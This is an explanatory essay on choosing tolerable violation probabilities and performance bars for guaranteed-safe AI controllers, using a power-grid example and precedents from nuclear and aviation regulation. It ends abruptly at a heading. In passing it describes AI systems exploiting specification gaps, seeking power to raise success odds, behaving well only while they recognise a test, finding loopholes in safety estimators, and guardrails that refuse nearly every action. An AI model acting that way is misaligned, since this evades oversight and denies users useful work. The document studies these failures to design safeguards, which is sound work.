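# Setting acceptable violation probabilities and performance bars for guaranteed-safe AI controllers under competition

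## Guaranteed-safe controllers and the two numbers they need

A guaranteed-safe controller is an automatic decision-making system that people deploy only once they have a proof, or a sound upper bound, showing that it will break a written safety requirement with at most some small probability. Engineers already produce such guarantees for drones, robots and medical-device software. Since 2022, some AI researchers have argued for extending the method to far more capable systems, including large neural networks whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Anyone who uses the method has to choose two numbers that no theorem provides: the probability of failure they will tolerate, and the level of performance at which the controller is good enough to use.

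Balancing an electricity grid will serve as the running example. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so grid operators tell power stations and batteries to raise or lower their output. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a British research programme, lists grid balancing among the early tests for a guaranteed-safe controller and notes that storage and renewable supply make the task especially complex. Suppose a company trains a neural network to read the state of the grid every few seconds and issue the instructions itself. What would the operator need to know before letting the network do this?

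### Policy, world model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest general account of the design. The controller is a *policy*, a rule that takes all observations and actions so far and returns either the next action or probabilities over possible actions. The design has three other components.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the controller's actions affect its surroundings. For the grid, it would contain the physics of power flow, failure rates for generators, and forecasts of wind and demand. Only some of the uncertainty in the model comes with usable probabilities. Economists call the rest Knightian uncertainty, and human behaviour is the obvious case. Nobody can put a trustworthy probability on how a million households will respond to a new tariff. The model can instead list a range of possible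 responses, and the guarantee then has to hold for every one of them.

The *safety specification* is the formal statement of which effects are acceptable. A simple one for the grid might require that the frequency stay inside a given band and that no district lose power for more than a few minutes. Because the specification refers to the world model, it can cover what happens to people and equipment as well as the signals the controller sends out. Dalrymple gives a more elaborate version, an upper limit on the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

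The *verifier* is the procedure that proves or bounds how well the policy meets the specification in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. A level 9 verifier gives a sound bound, which means the true probability of failure under the world model is never higher than the stated figure. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

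Reaching those levels for a neural network is hard. Ammann's revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026 says that directly proving a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". Ammann proposes looking instead for a certificate, a compact mathematical object whose existence implies the property. A classical example is the Lyapunov function, which shows that a system settles down. Certificates are hard to find but easy to check, so an untrusted AI can search for them while a small, trusted program checks them.

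All of this holds only relative to the world model, and a footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* shows how to account for errors in that model. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a policy proved to meet the specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. A grid controller that acts every four seconds takes 21,600 steps a day. If its model has a one-in-a-million chance of error per step, even a flawless proof supports a probability of only about 97.9 per cent that the controller will meet its specification for the whole day. A small chance of model error per step can therefore add up to far more than the violation probability proved within the model.

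### The formal definition and what it leaves open

Appendix B of the same paper turns the description into mathematics. Let A be the set of actions, S the set of world states and O the set of observations. Write Δ(X) for the probability distributions over a set X, and 𝒫(X) for the subsets of X. Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models. The four parts are then:

- a policy π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A), from the history of observations and actions to a distribution over next actions;
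- a world model m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S)), from a state and an action to a set of distributions over what comes next;
- a safety specification ψ : Π × M → [0, 1], which gives each pairing of policy and model a value between 0 and 1;
- a verifier V_ψ : Π × M → 𝒫([0, 1]), which computes or estimates that value, often as an interval.

A guaranteed-safe system is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V_ψ⟩ for which V_ψ(π, m) lies in "some permissible set".

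The mathematics does not determine that set. Let ψ be the probability that the grid controller meets its specification over a year, and suppose the verifier returns the interval from 0.9995 to 1. Whether that interval is acceptable depends on which probabilities someone has declared permissible. If they had declared everything above 0.9 permissible, a controller with nearly a one-in-ten chance of a serious blackout each year would also satisfy the definition. The paper's informal version of the definition adds that the specification should encode "societal risk criteria", ideally settled by collective deliberation, but gives no figure.

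### The violation probability and the performance bar

The missing figure is the *violation probability*, ε, which is the largest probability of breaking the safety specification that people will tolerate for a stated unit of exposure. If ψ measures the probability of compliance, choosing ε means accepting any value of ψ from 1 − ε to 1. The unit matters a great deal, since a grid with a one-in-a-thousand chance of violation per hour is far less safe than one with the same chance per year.

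A low violation probability does not make a controller useful. A policy that copied the most cautious dispatch plan on file might pass every safety check but save no money. A second number, the *performance bar*, τ, therefore sets the level of task performance a policy must reach to be eligible for deployment. Appendix B has no separate symbol for it. Some of the paper's worked examples include the task in the specification itself, so that a household robot has to clean rooms as well as avoid hurting anyone. Dalrymple's programme thesis puts safety criteria alongside task success and aims to improve on "both performance and robustness versus existing operations", which in effect sets τ at the level today's operators achieve.

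Write p(π) for the highest violation probability that the verifier leaves open for a policy, and J(π) for the policy's performance, which for the grid could be the percentage saved on running costs. The eligible policies are

E(ε, τ) = { π ∈ Π : p(π) ≤ ε and J(π) ≥ τ }.

A hypothetical set of candidates shows how the two conditions work together.

| Candidate | Violation probability per year, p(π) | Saving on running costs, J(π) |
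|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| B | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| C | 1 in 2,000 | 6% |
| D | 1 in 1,200 | 9% |
| E | 1 in 50 | 14% |

With ε at 1 in 1,000 per year and τ at 3 per cent, candidate A fails because it is not useful enough, and E fails because it is not safe enough. B, C and D are eligible. The best performance available within the safety limit is D's 9 per cent. This is the *constrained maximum*, J*(ε). The *slack* is the difference between it and the bar, here six percentage points.

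### Good enough versus best

The operator's choice among B, C and D depends on the decision rule. *Maximizing* means choosing the allowed policy with the highest performance, which is D. *Satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting any policy that meets the bar, with no preference for those that exceed it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes Simon's idea as behaviour organized around an aspiration level instead of an optimum. It treats this as more than a way to approximate optimizing with less effort, because reaching the acceptable range changes what the agent does next. For example, a satisficing operator with a certified copy of B can stop looking for other policies.

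The distinction depends on how an agent makes a choice, which one cannot always tell from the result. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, from SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that do not maximize, reserves the word "maximizer" for an agent whose algorithm takes in an objective function and searches for its maximum. Without that condition, every agent would qualify, since for any action someone could afterwards invent a function that the action maximizes.

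Stirling, Goodrich and Packard object that Simon's aspiration levels are arbitrary, a well-known weakness of his approach. Setting a level too low gives up performance for no benefit, while setting it too high may leave no solution, and the theory offers no guidance on where to set it. In the grid example, a bar of 10 per cent would leave the eligible set empty unless somebody also relaxed ε enough to admit E.

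The main reason to want a controller that stops at good enough is the *specification gap*, the harm that people care about but that the formal specification leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. No one knows how to write a level 7 specification, so any real specification has gaps. The grid specification above covers frequency and long outages, but not wear to transformers or whether the short outages it permits always fall on the same poor neighbourhood.

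A gap like this may do little damage until a system optimizes hard. A search for the last percentage point of savings will tend to find it in whatever the specification leaves unprotected, because everything else is off limits. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* applies the law to safety specifications. It aims for a specification that a system can satisfy completely, and explains in a footnote that complete satisfaction relieves the optimization pressure.

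*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents a planning algorithm motivated by the same worry. The user gives the agent a region of acceptable results, such as ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. The algorithm then guarantees that the expected totals fall inside the region, provided the region is feasible. Since many courses of action meet this requirement, the agent can choose among them using extra safety criteria that favour more conservative behaviour. The grid operator could similarly choose B over D because B switches equipment less abruptly, even though the specification doesn't require that.

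There are real doubts about how much protection satisficing gives. The eligible set contains every policy that passes both tests, including any that reach 4 per cent by exploiting a gap in the specification, so satisficing reduces the pressure to exploit such gaps but does not close them. The benefit also depends on how one picks a policy from the set. SatisfIA describes its work as exploratory, with no clear conclusions yet.

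Another response is to write specifications so conservative that the gaps hardly matter. In *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple compares this to keeping music below 80 decibels, where one can be confident that it will not damage anyone's hearing without understanding music. They write that he is optimistic about finding requirements that ensure safety for a few weeks, but they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky, given how much influence the system would have.

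The fruit-buying agent has no use for an eleventh apple. In the grid example, however, whoever collects the saving on running costs always benefits from a larger one, so someone always has a reason to want τ higher.

### From the Open Agency Architecture to Safeguarded AI

The current proposals go back to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a December 2022 blog post by David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad. The post proposed separating three jobs that a single neural network usually does together: learning a model of the world, planning against that model, and acting in real time. Dalrymple wanted an AI system powerful enough to end the period of acute danger from advanced AI without creating worse dangers of its own. Both numbers appear in rough form in questions and answers that Dalrymple added beneath the post. There, the formal property to be proved is meant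 to imply limits on some of the most important bad things together with a "baseline minimum of good things", for instance that everyone keeps at least their previous standard of living.

The post's design combined satisficing with a kind of maximizing, because it included a "bargaining solver" to select a policy that no stakeholder could improve on without another losing out. Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems*, from August 2023, came closer to setting a performance bar. It describes a system whose score for completing a task stops rising at "a reasonable probability, e.g. 98%". In an uncertain world, an agent can nearly always make success slightly more likely by gaining more power, and a cap removes the incentive to do so. For a grid controller without a cap, the surest way to balance supply and demand might be to take control of demand as well.

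In February 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published the first version of Dalrymple's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which also contains a simple game-theoretic model of whether rival AI developers would accept such restrictions. In May Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which gathered several research agendas under one definition. The programme has since shifted its focus to verification tools and cybersecurity, as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains. In the revised thesis, Ammann still leaves acceptable risk for people to decide, and considers how to make those decisions legitimate to the people they affect.

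For the grid, the people deciding might be the company that built the controller, the operator who buys it, a regulator, or the households that would lose power if it failed. They will not all want the same ε or τ, and their choices will depend partly on what competitors do. Dalrymple concedes in the thesis that a system's safety matters little unless the system is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". Suppose the operator has chosen candidate B, which saves 4 per cent, and a neighbouring grid announces a saving of 8 per cent. The operator might keep the performance bar where it is, raise it until only candidate D qualifies, or start to wonder whether one in a thousand was too strict. This leaves open who should pick the two numbers and whether they would stay fixed once rivals began to compete.

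## What a tolerated violation probability means

The grid operator in the running example set ε at one in a thousand per year. This figure has a definite meaning only once people specify the unit of exposure, the severity of the harm, the alternative used for comparison, and the world model behind the calculation. Changing any one of these can move the figure by orders of magnitude, even if the controller stays the same.

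### From one hour to a whole fleet

Suppose a vendor's certificate puts the chance of a violation at no more than one in a million per hour. For an operator with a single controller, that comes to a little under 1 per cent a year, because a year has 8,760 hours. Now suppose the vendor sells 10,000 controllers to local networks, all of them run all year, and each is exactly at its limit. The expected number of violations is

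10,000 × 8,760 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 88 per year.

If a regulator wanted the whole fleet to cause no more than 0.01 violations a year, or one a century, each controller would have to stay below

0.01 / (10,000 × 8,760) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

or about 1.1 in ten billion. A limit per controller also gets weaker as the product succeeds. A vendor who doubles its sales doubles the expected harm, and no individual controller breaches its limit.

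The expected number of failures is the same whether or not the failures are independent, but independence strongly affects how many happen at once. Ten thousand copies of one neural network share the same weaknesses, so a weather pattern that the network handles badly could black out hundreds of local grids in the same hour. The average could stay at 88 failures a year even if most years had few or none and an occasional year had thousands together. Neighbouring grids could not then help each other, so the damage would probably be much worse than one would expect from the average.

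A limit set over a shorter unit, such as a single action, can look strict when it isn't. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 0.1 chance of ending in disaster. The chance of disaster during the run is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. To keep the whole run at 1 per cent, each action would have to stay below about 4 in 10,000. A grid controller that acts every four seconds takes 900 actions an hour, so an hourly limit of one in a million allows about 1.1 in a billion for each action.

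Some guarantees also cover only a finite horizon. Dalrymple asks for policies with such guarantees, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system should shut down or move to a safe mode if nobody has verified it again by the end of that horizon. Short horizons make verification easier because there are fewer possible futures to cover, but they do not make the whole year safer unless ε shrinks with them. A limit of one in a thousand per month, renewed twelve times, allows a violation probability of about 1.2 per cent a year.

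### How bad the violation is

The simplest specifications sort outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, and a single ε covers all the unacceptable ones. Under the grid specification, a six-minute outage in one district and a week-long national blackout would each count as one violation. An ε that most people would accept for the district outage would be reckless for the national blackout.

The usual remedy is a societal risk curve, as Dalrymple and colleagues call it, which gives a yearly frequency for adverse events of each magnitude. A regulator might, for instance, allow a district outage once in ten years, a regional one once in a thousand, and a national blackout once in a million. The controller must then meet several specifications, each with its own ε. The numerical limits in nuclear power and aviation also depend on how severe the outcome is.

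The threshold for what counts as harm needs as much care as the tolerated probability. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the harm rate in a test of a language model depends on the scoring rule as well as on the model. A judge that also counts borderline answers will find a higher rate in the same model. Likewise, a grid vendor could report a lower violation probability without changing the controller if it persuaded the regulator to count outages only after ten minutes instead of five.

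### Harm compared with what?

Blackouts happened before anyone built AI controllers, so it matters whether ε covers all blackouts or only the ones the controller brings about. Consider 1,000 equally likely winters, with invented figures:

| | Blackout with the controller | No blackout with the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout if the controller does nothing | 4 | 6 |
| No blackout if the controller does nothing | 2 | 988 |

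The controller reduces the total probability of a blackout from 10 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000, a net improvement of 4 in 1,000. But in 2 winters out of 1,000 it causes a blackout that would not otherwise have happened. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the controller exceeds the limit when ε applies to total harm or to harm it causes, but easily meets it when ε applies to net change.

The example specification in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis limits harm caused. Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026 keeps the idea but words it more loosely, as a bound on harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual", which could mean either harm caused or net change. The difference matters ethically because a limit on net change lets the controller offset harm to new victims by saving other people, while a limit on harm caused might rule out a controller that prevents most blackouts but shifts a few onto households that would otherwise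 have been safe. A limit on total harm avoids that problem but holds the controller responsible for storm damage it can't prevent.

"Doing nothing" needs a definition too. For a chatbot it can mean staying silent. For the grid it could mean handing control back to human operators, or leaving every generator at its last setting, which would soon cause a blackout. Almost any controller looks harmless compared with one that never changes the settings. In an appendix on harm, Dalrymple and colleagues address this by adding a default level of utility to the causal model. They say an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. Someone still has to choose the default, and they describe the definition as only a starting point. They also note that a safety-critical system needs a trustworthy backup, since nobody can safely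 switch off the controller of a moving car. For the grid, that backup seems the most sensible baseline, because it is what would run in the controller's place.

### Model error as a floor

However carefully people choose the unit, severity and comparison, an error in the world model can undo the guarantee. The earlier formula for model error, (1 − δ)ⁿ over n steps, also shows how small an ε is worth proving. Suppose a certificate limits violations to one in a million over a run of 1,000 steps, and the model has a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong at each step. The chance of at least one model error during the run may then be as high as

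1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095.

The proof therefore gives no guarantee for about 9.5 per cent of the probability. That is about 95,000 times the certified violation probability, so tightening the certificate to one in a billion would make no practical difference.

Fewer than 9.5 per cent of runs may end in a violation, because many model errors are harmless, such as a slightly wrong wind forecast on a mild day. But the proof doesn't show that the errors will be harmless, and there is some reason to expect harmful ones when the system optimizes hard. A policy may score unusually well in the model because the model is wrong about the situations the policy relies on.

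In practice, then, lowering ε below roughly n times δ achieves very little, and the effort would be better spent improving the model than the proof. In the example, the model's error probability would have to fall to about one in a billion per step before the certified violation probability of one in a million meant much.

Engineers can lower the floor by widening the ranges of behaviour that the model allows for, though the controller must then guard against more possibilities and will probably perform worse. They can also monitor the system while it runs, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, and hand control to the backup when observations stop matching the model. Monitoring helps only if it catches the error before the damage happens.

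It is less clear how anyone would know δ. To show that a model errs less than once in a billion steps, someone has to compare its predictions with reality over billions of steps.

### Why tests cannot confirm tiny probabilities

If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). When np equals 3, that chance is about 5 per cent. So after n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur applies the same calculation to language models and finds that ruling out a 1 per cent harm rate with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 harmless responses in a row.

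In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. Under the rule, the 95 per cent upper bound is about three in a million. A car that failed once per million miles on average would still complete a clean million-mile test about 37 per cent of the time, so the original claim holds at only about 63 per cent confidence. That may count as "probably", but it is weak support for a safety case. Three million clean miles would justify the claim at 95 per cent confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues do warn that the inference covers only the test conditions, and that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them.

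Safety engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements for failure probabilities below 10⁻⁹ per hour prompted their earlier work. By the rule of three, confirming that a system meets such a requirement would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one machine and 34 years for 10,000 machines running in parallel. Confirming the fleet target of 0.01 violations a year would take 300 years of violation-free operation by the entire fleet. Any significant software update would restart the count.

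Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found that statistical methods require excessive amounts of testing, and that models which extrapolate from a program's improving record do not remove this need. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that requirements for the most critical software are often at or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that developers do not usually demonstrate rigorously that they have met them. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that one can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

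Redundant components can make failure much rarer, but showing that they do raises the same testing problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that two components, each failing at most once in n uses, will fail together at most once in n² uses if their failures are independent. If two detectors each miss one hazard in 100,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss one in ten billion. But if 1 per cent of their misses share a cause, such as fog, the joint rate rises to about one in ten million, a thousand times higher. Butler and Finelli identify independence between separately written programs as the key assumption of fault-tolerant software. Confirming that independence at these rates would mean counting joint failures that almost never occur.

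A better-targeted test can provide more evidence than a larger one. Kaur calculates that once a harm rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result from 100,000 passive trials cannot shift the odds between that rate and half that rate by even a factor of two. If an attack succeeds on 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, one failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts do at a harm rate of one in a thousand. Those two percentages are difficult to estimate because doing so requires a supply of models already known to be safe or unsafe. Bengio also warns, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, that capable systems may recognize a test and behave well until it ends.

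Extremely small probabilities therefore have to be justified by arguments from how the system works. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation*, also from NASA, that life-critical computing needs formal mathematical validation, and that this is tractable only if engineers design the system for it from the start. Large neural networks are not designed this way, so researchers have looked for ways to check their actions one at a time.

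### Checking each action as it comes

Bengio proposes estimating the risk of each action just before the system takes it, and rejecting the action if an upper bound on the probability of harm exceeds a threshold. A *guardrail* of this kind requires only a collection of candidate theories that includes the true one, not a single correct world model.

Bengio and colleagues introduce the idea with a committee whose members each have a different theory of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of the danger is risky because the member who is right may be in the minority. Taking the most pessimistic estimate is always safe, but some theories are very implausible, so the guardrail should use the most pessimistic estimate from the theories that the evidence hasn't discredited.

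The main theorem makes this precise for data that change over time and depend on what the agent does. Start with a countable set of theories, give each a prior probability, and update by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. Rank the theories by their current probability. Choose a cut-off α between 0 and 1, and keep a theory if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let h* be the true theory, P(h*) its prior probability, and η the tolerated chance that the whole method fails. If α < η · P(h*), then with probability at least 1 − η the following holds at every time and for every action:

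true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

Data generated by the true theory seldom count heavily against it, and the chance that its probability ever falls below η times its prior is at most η. Unless that happens, its probability stays above α, so it always passes the cut-off, and the highest estimate among the theories kept is at least as high as the true theory's. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent data from a fixed distribution. After enough observations, the single theory with the largest product of plausibility and predicted harm gives an upper bound, though the theorem does not establish how many observations are enough.

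They tested both versions on a small gambling problem designed so that profit conflicts with safety. An agent chooses among ten options, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay, and the agent learns about it from noisy rewards. If a reward goes above a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode ends after 25 steps, or earlier if the guardrail rejects every option. They ran 10,000 episodes at several rejection thresholds and compared the new guardrails with two others, one that averaged over all theories and one that had access to the true theory.

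When α was close to 0, the main guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. Intermediate values gave results similar to those of simple averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. Even the guardrail with access to the true theory allowed many deaths at a threshold of 0.1 per action, for the reason shown in the 25-step calculation above.

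These results are less encouraging than they first look because of the theorem's condition on α. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so a guarantee with 95 per cent confidence requires α below about 0.00005. That is well within the range where the agent does almost nothing useful. At larger values, the guardrail still overestimated harm more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for actions that were not very dangerous. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate. An operator with any serious performance bar might find that no policy can meet it while the guarantee holds.

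Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among the open problems they want to solve. Others include computing the probabilities at realistic scale, correcting for errors in a learned estimator, and making sure the agent has not learned to find loopholes in that estimator. No large-scale system has this guarantee yet.

The follow-up work, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that predicts the consequences of its own answers and withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. (The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) People must choose two thresholds, one that applies to each answer and one that limits the added risk from the whole deployment.

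When the limit is set in log-odds, the absolute increase in risk it allows depends on the starting risk. An allowed increase of 0.1 multiplies the odds of harm by about 1.105. If the chance of harm was one in a million, this adds roughly one in ten million. If it was 10 per cent, the same limit lets it rise to about 10.9 per cent, an absolute increase nearly 90,000 times as large.

The safety theorem in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper concerns another probability, the chance that training produces a predictor whose deployment would exceed the overall limit. It assumes that such predictors are rare before training and that training does not make them much more common. The argument leaves out errors caused by too little data or computing power, and it measures safety against the best inference from the available data, which may itself be wrong. For a grid operator, these are probably the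 most likely causes of failure. The paper also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and says that cases where abstaining is itself risky need separate analysis.

### Are loose guarantees easier to obtain?

Some sceptics of formal verification doubt that settling for a violation probability of one in a hundred would help when one in a billion is out of reach. They argue that for a DNA synthesis machine that must not produce dangerous pathogens, even a proof that gave only 50 per cent confidence would need a detailed model of the machine, the biology and the people using it, and whoever could build that model might be able to get close to certainty. They add that a loose guarantee would be of little use in this case, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. At a 1 per cent chance per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has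 about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI answer that their approach has never depended on certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues accept probabilistic specifications and even some estimates that become correct only as computation grows without limit. During 2024, Dalrymple broadened a thesis that had covered only sound bounds to include asymptotic estimates that incorporate adversarial training. This shows that supporters think weaker guarantees are worth having, but not whether those guarantees take fewer resources to produce.

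Methods that calibrate a safety filter on past data give better evidence that loose guarantees can be easier to obtain. *CORA* (2026) does this for AI agents that operate mobile phone apps. A model scores the risk of each proposed action, and the method uses labelled examples to choose the highest score at which the agent may still proceed. If new cases resemble the calibration data, the expected rate of harmful actions that get through stays below a limit the user has chosen, such as 1 per cent. The method needs no theory of why actions cause harm. Its formula requires at least 99 examples for a 1 per cent limit, even if none of the actions let through is harmful, and 999,999 for a limit of one in a million, about 10,000 times as many.

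The 1 per cent limit is also weaker than it may appear, because it applies to all proposed actions. If the filter lets only half of them through, as many as 2 per cent of the actions the agent carries out could be harmful. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that such a certificate holds for a fixed distribution of cases, and that a filter can satisfy it by blocking everything. Once blocking one action changes what the agent proposes next, scores from earlier data may not show how often the filter will miss real harm or stop harmless actions.

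The two sides seem to have different kinds of evidence in mind. When the evidence is a record of past cases, the number of cases needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, so loosening the limit greatly reduces it. When the evidence is a proof, most of the work goes into the world model and the specification, which are needed whether ε is one in a hundred or one in a billion. The sceptics are largely right about the DNA machine, because an attacker looks for the rare failure and past cases are a poor guide to the next attempt.

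A grid operator faces both situations. Short local outages are common enough that a few thousand records might support a loose limit on their probability, provided the new controller does not change conditions too much. A national blackout may not appear in the records, so any ε for it has to come from a model, and the model's error rate determines how small an ε is meaningful.

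## How a tolerable probability is derived in nuclear power, aviation and AI

Regulators decided how much risk to accept from reactors and airliners long before anyone proposed a guaranteed-safe AI controller. They used several methods to reach figures such as one in a billion per flight hour, and each method relies on assumptions that people tend to forget when they quote the figure alone.

### Risks people already accept

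In a 1969 article in *Science*, the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr argued that a society's past behaviour reveals which risks it will accept. This method, known as revealed preference, compares the death rates of familiar activities with their benefits to guide decisions about new technologies. Starr concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. He counted about four deaths a year per million-kilowatt conventional power station and used this as a benchmark for nuclear power.

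The main objection is that people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. In 1980 the committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on reactor safety also compared nuclear power with coal, but counted deaths from pollution. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history, gives the committee's estimate for coal as 10 to 200 deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours. For a million-kilowatt station running all year, that is about 9 to 175 deaths, or 2 to 44 times Starr's figure. Because even the experts' estimate spanned a factor of 20, few people living near coal plants can have knowingly agreed to the risk.

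Starr later proposed limits for reactors, with an upper bound of 1 death per 10,000 people per year and a much lower design target. The NRC history gives the target both as 10⁻⁸ and as 0.1 deaths per million, which is 10⁻⁷. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) repeats both versions, so anyone using the target could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### A small fraction of everyday risk

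Under the NRC's 1986 safety goals, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for an average person within a mile of the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Later industry guidance, which the NRC endorsed with clarifications, converts these goals into limits of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per plant-year. At 0.1 per cent, these limits imply background risks of about 1 in 2,000 a year for fatal accidents and 1 in 500 for fatal cancer.

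The Commission chose 0.1 per cent because it thought people living near a plant would then have no special reason to worry. Many in the industry had wanted 1 per cent. The choice depended on a judgement about how much added risk is significant, which no calculation could have settled.

Predicting deaths requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and much else, so the agency also uses two simpler figures. One is a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. The other is a frequency of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years for a large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate. Neither figure appears in the 1986 statement. The Commission dropped a core-melt objective from the final text, then endorsed the core-damage figure as a benchmark in 1990. Agency staff proposed the early-release figure in 1997.

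*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, says that US nuclear operators must demonstrate a core-damage frequency below 1 in 10,000. But in 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission held that uncertainties were too great to use such objectives as licensing requirements. It wanted staff to use them mainly to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough.

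The 1986 statement suggested a limit of one in a million per reactor-year for any large release but did not define "large". Staff spent years looking for a definition. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent, and the Commission let them stop looking.

The goals also cover only deaths, so a reactor accident that killed nobody but made a region uninhabitable could satisfy both. The calculated risks that regulators compare with the goals can be unstable. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, points to two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that one was about 13 times more likely to have an accident than the other, then revised this to twice as likely.

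### Dividing up an accident budget

Aviation's best-known limit came from the certification of Concorde. As the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains, British regulators in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused about 10 per cent of these, which gave a budget of one in ten million. Checking the combined risk of every possible failure proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the budget equally:

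10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Nobody had counted the failure conditions, so the 100 was an assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000, each exactly at the limit, its total risk would be ten times the budget.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, applies the one-in-a-billion figure only to "statistically controllable" hazards and does not treat it as a target for the accident rate. Meeting the figure is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. A separate rule forbids designs in which any single failure can cause a catastrophe. One in a billion is not a measured failure rate for aircraft software, because developers may use development assurance for systems too complex to test exhaustively. This is a disciplined process of specifying, checking and documenting the design, and it becomes more rigorous as the possible consequences get worse.

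### Integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs. Khlaaf and Myers West give the bands for a system that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown:

| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
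| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Engineers estimate how often the hazard would occur without protection and divide that by the frequency they can tolerate. Suppose a grid controller would cause a regional blackout once in 10 years without a backup, and the regulator will accept one in 50,000 years. The backup must then reduce the risk 5,000-fold, so it can fail no more than 0.02 per cent of the times it is needed, which calls for SIL 3.

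The method doesn't settle the hardest question, which is how to choose the one-in-50,000 figure. Its arithmetic is also valid only if the backup fails independently of the controller, and a shared cause, such as a faulty sensor, would make both more likely to fail together.

### Tolerable, if reducing it further costs too much

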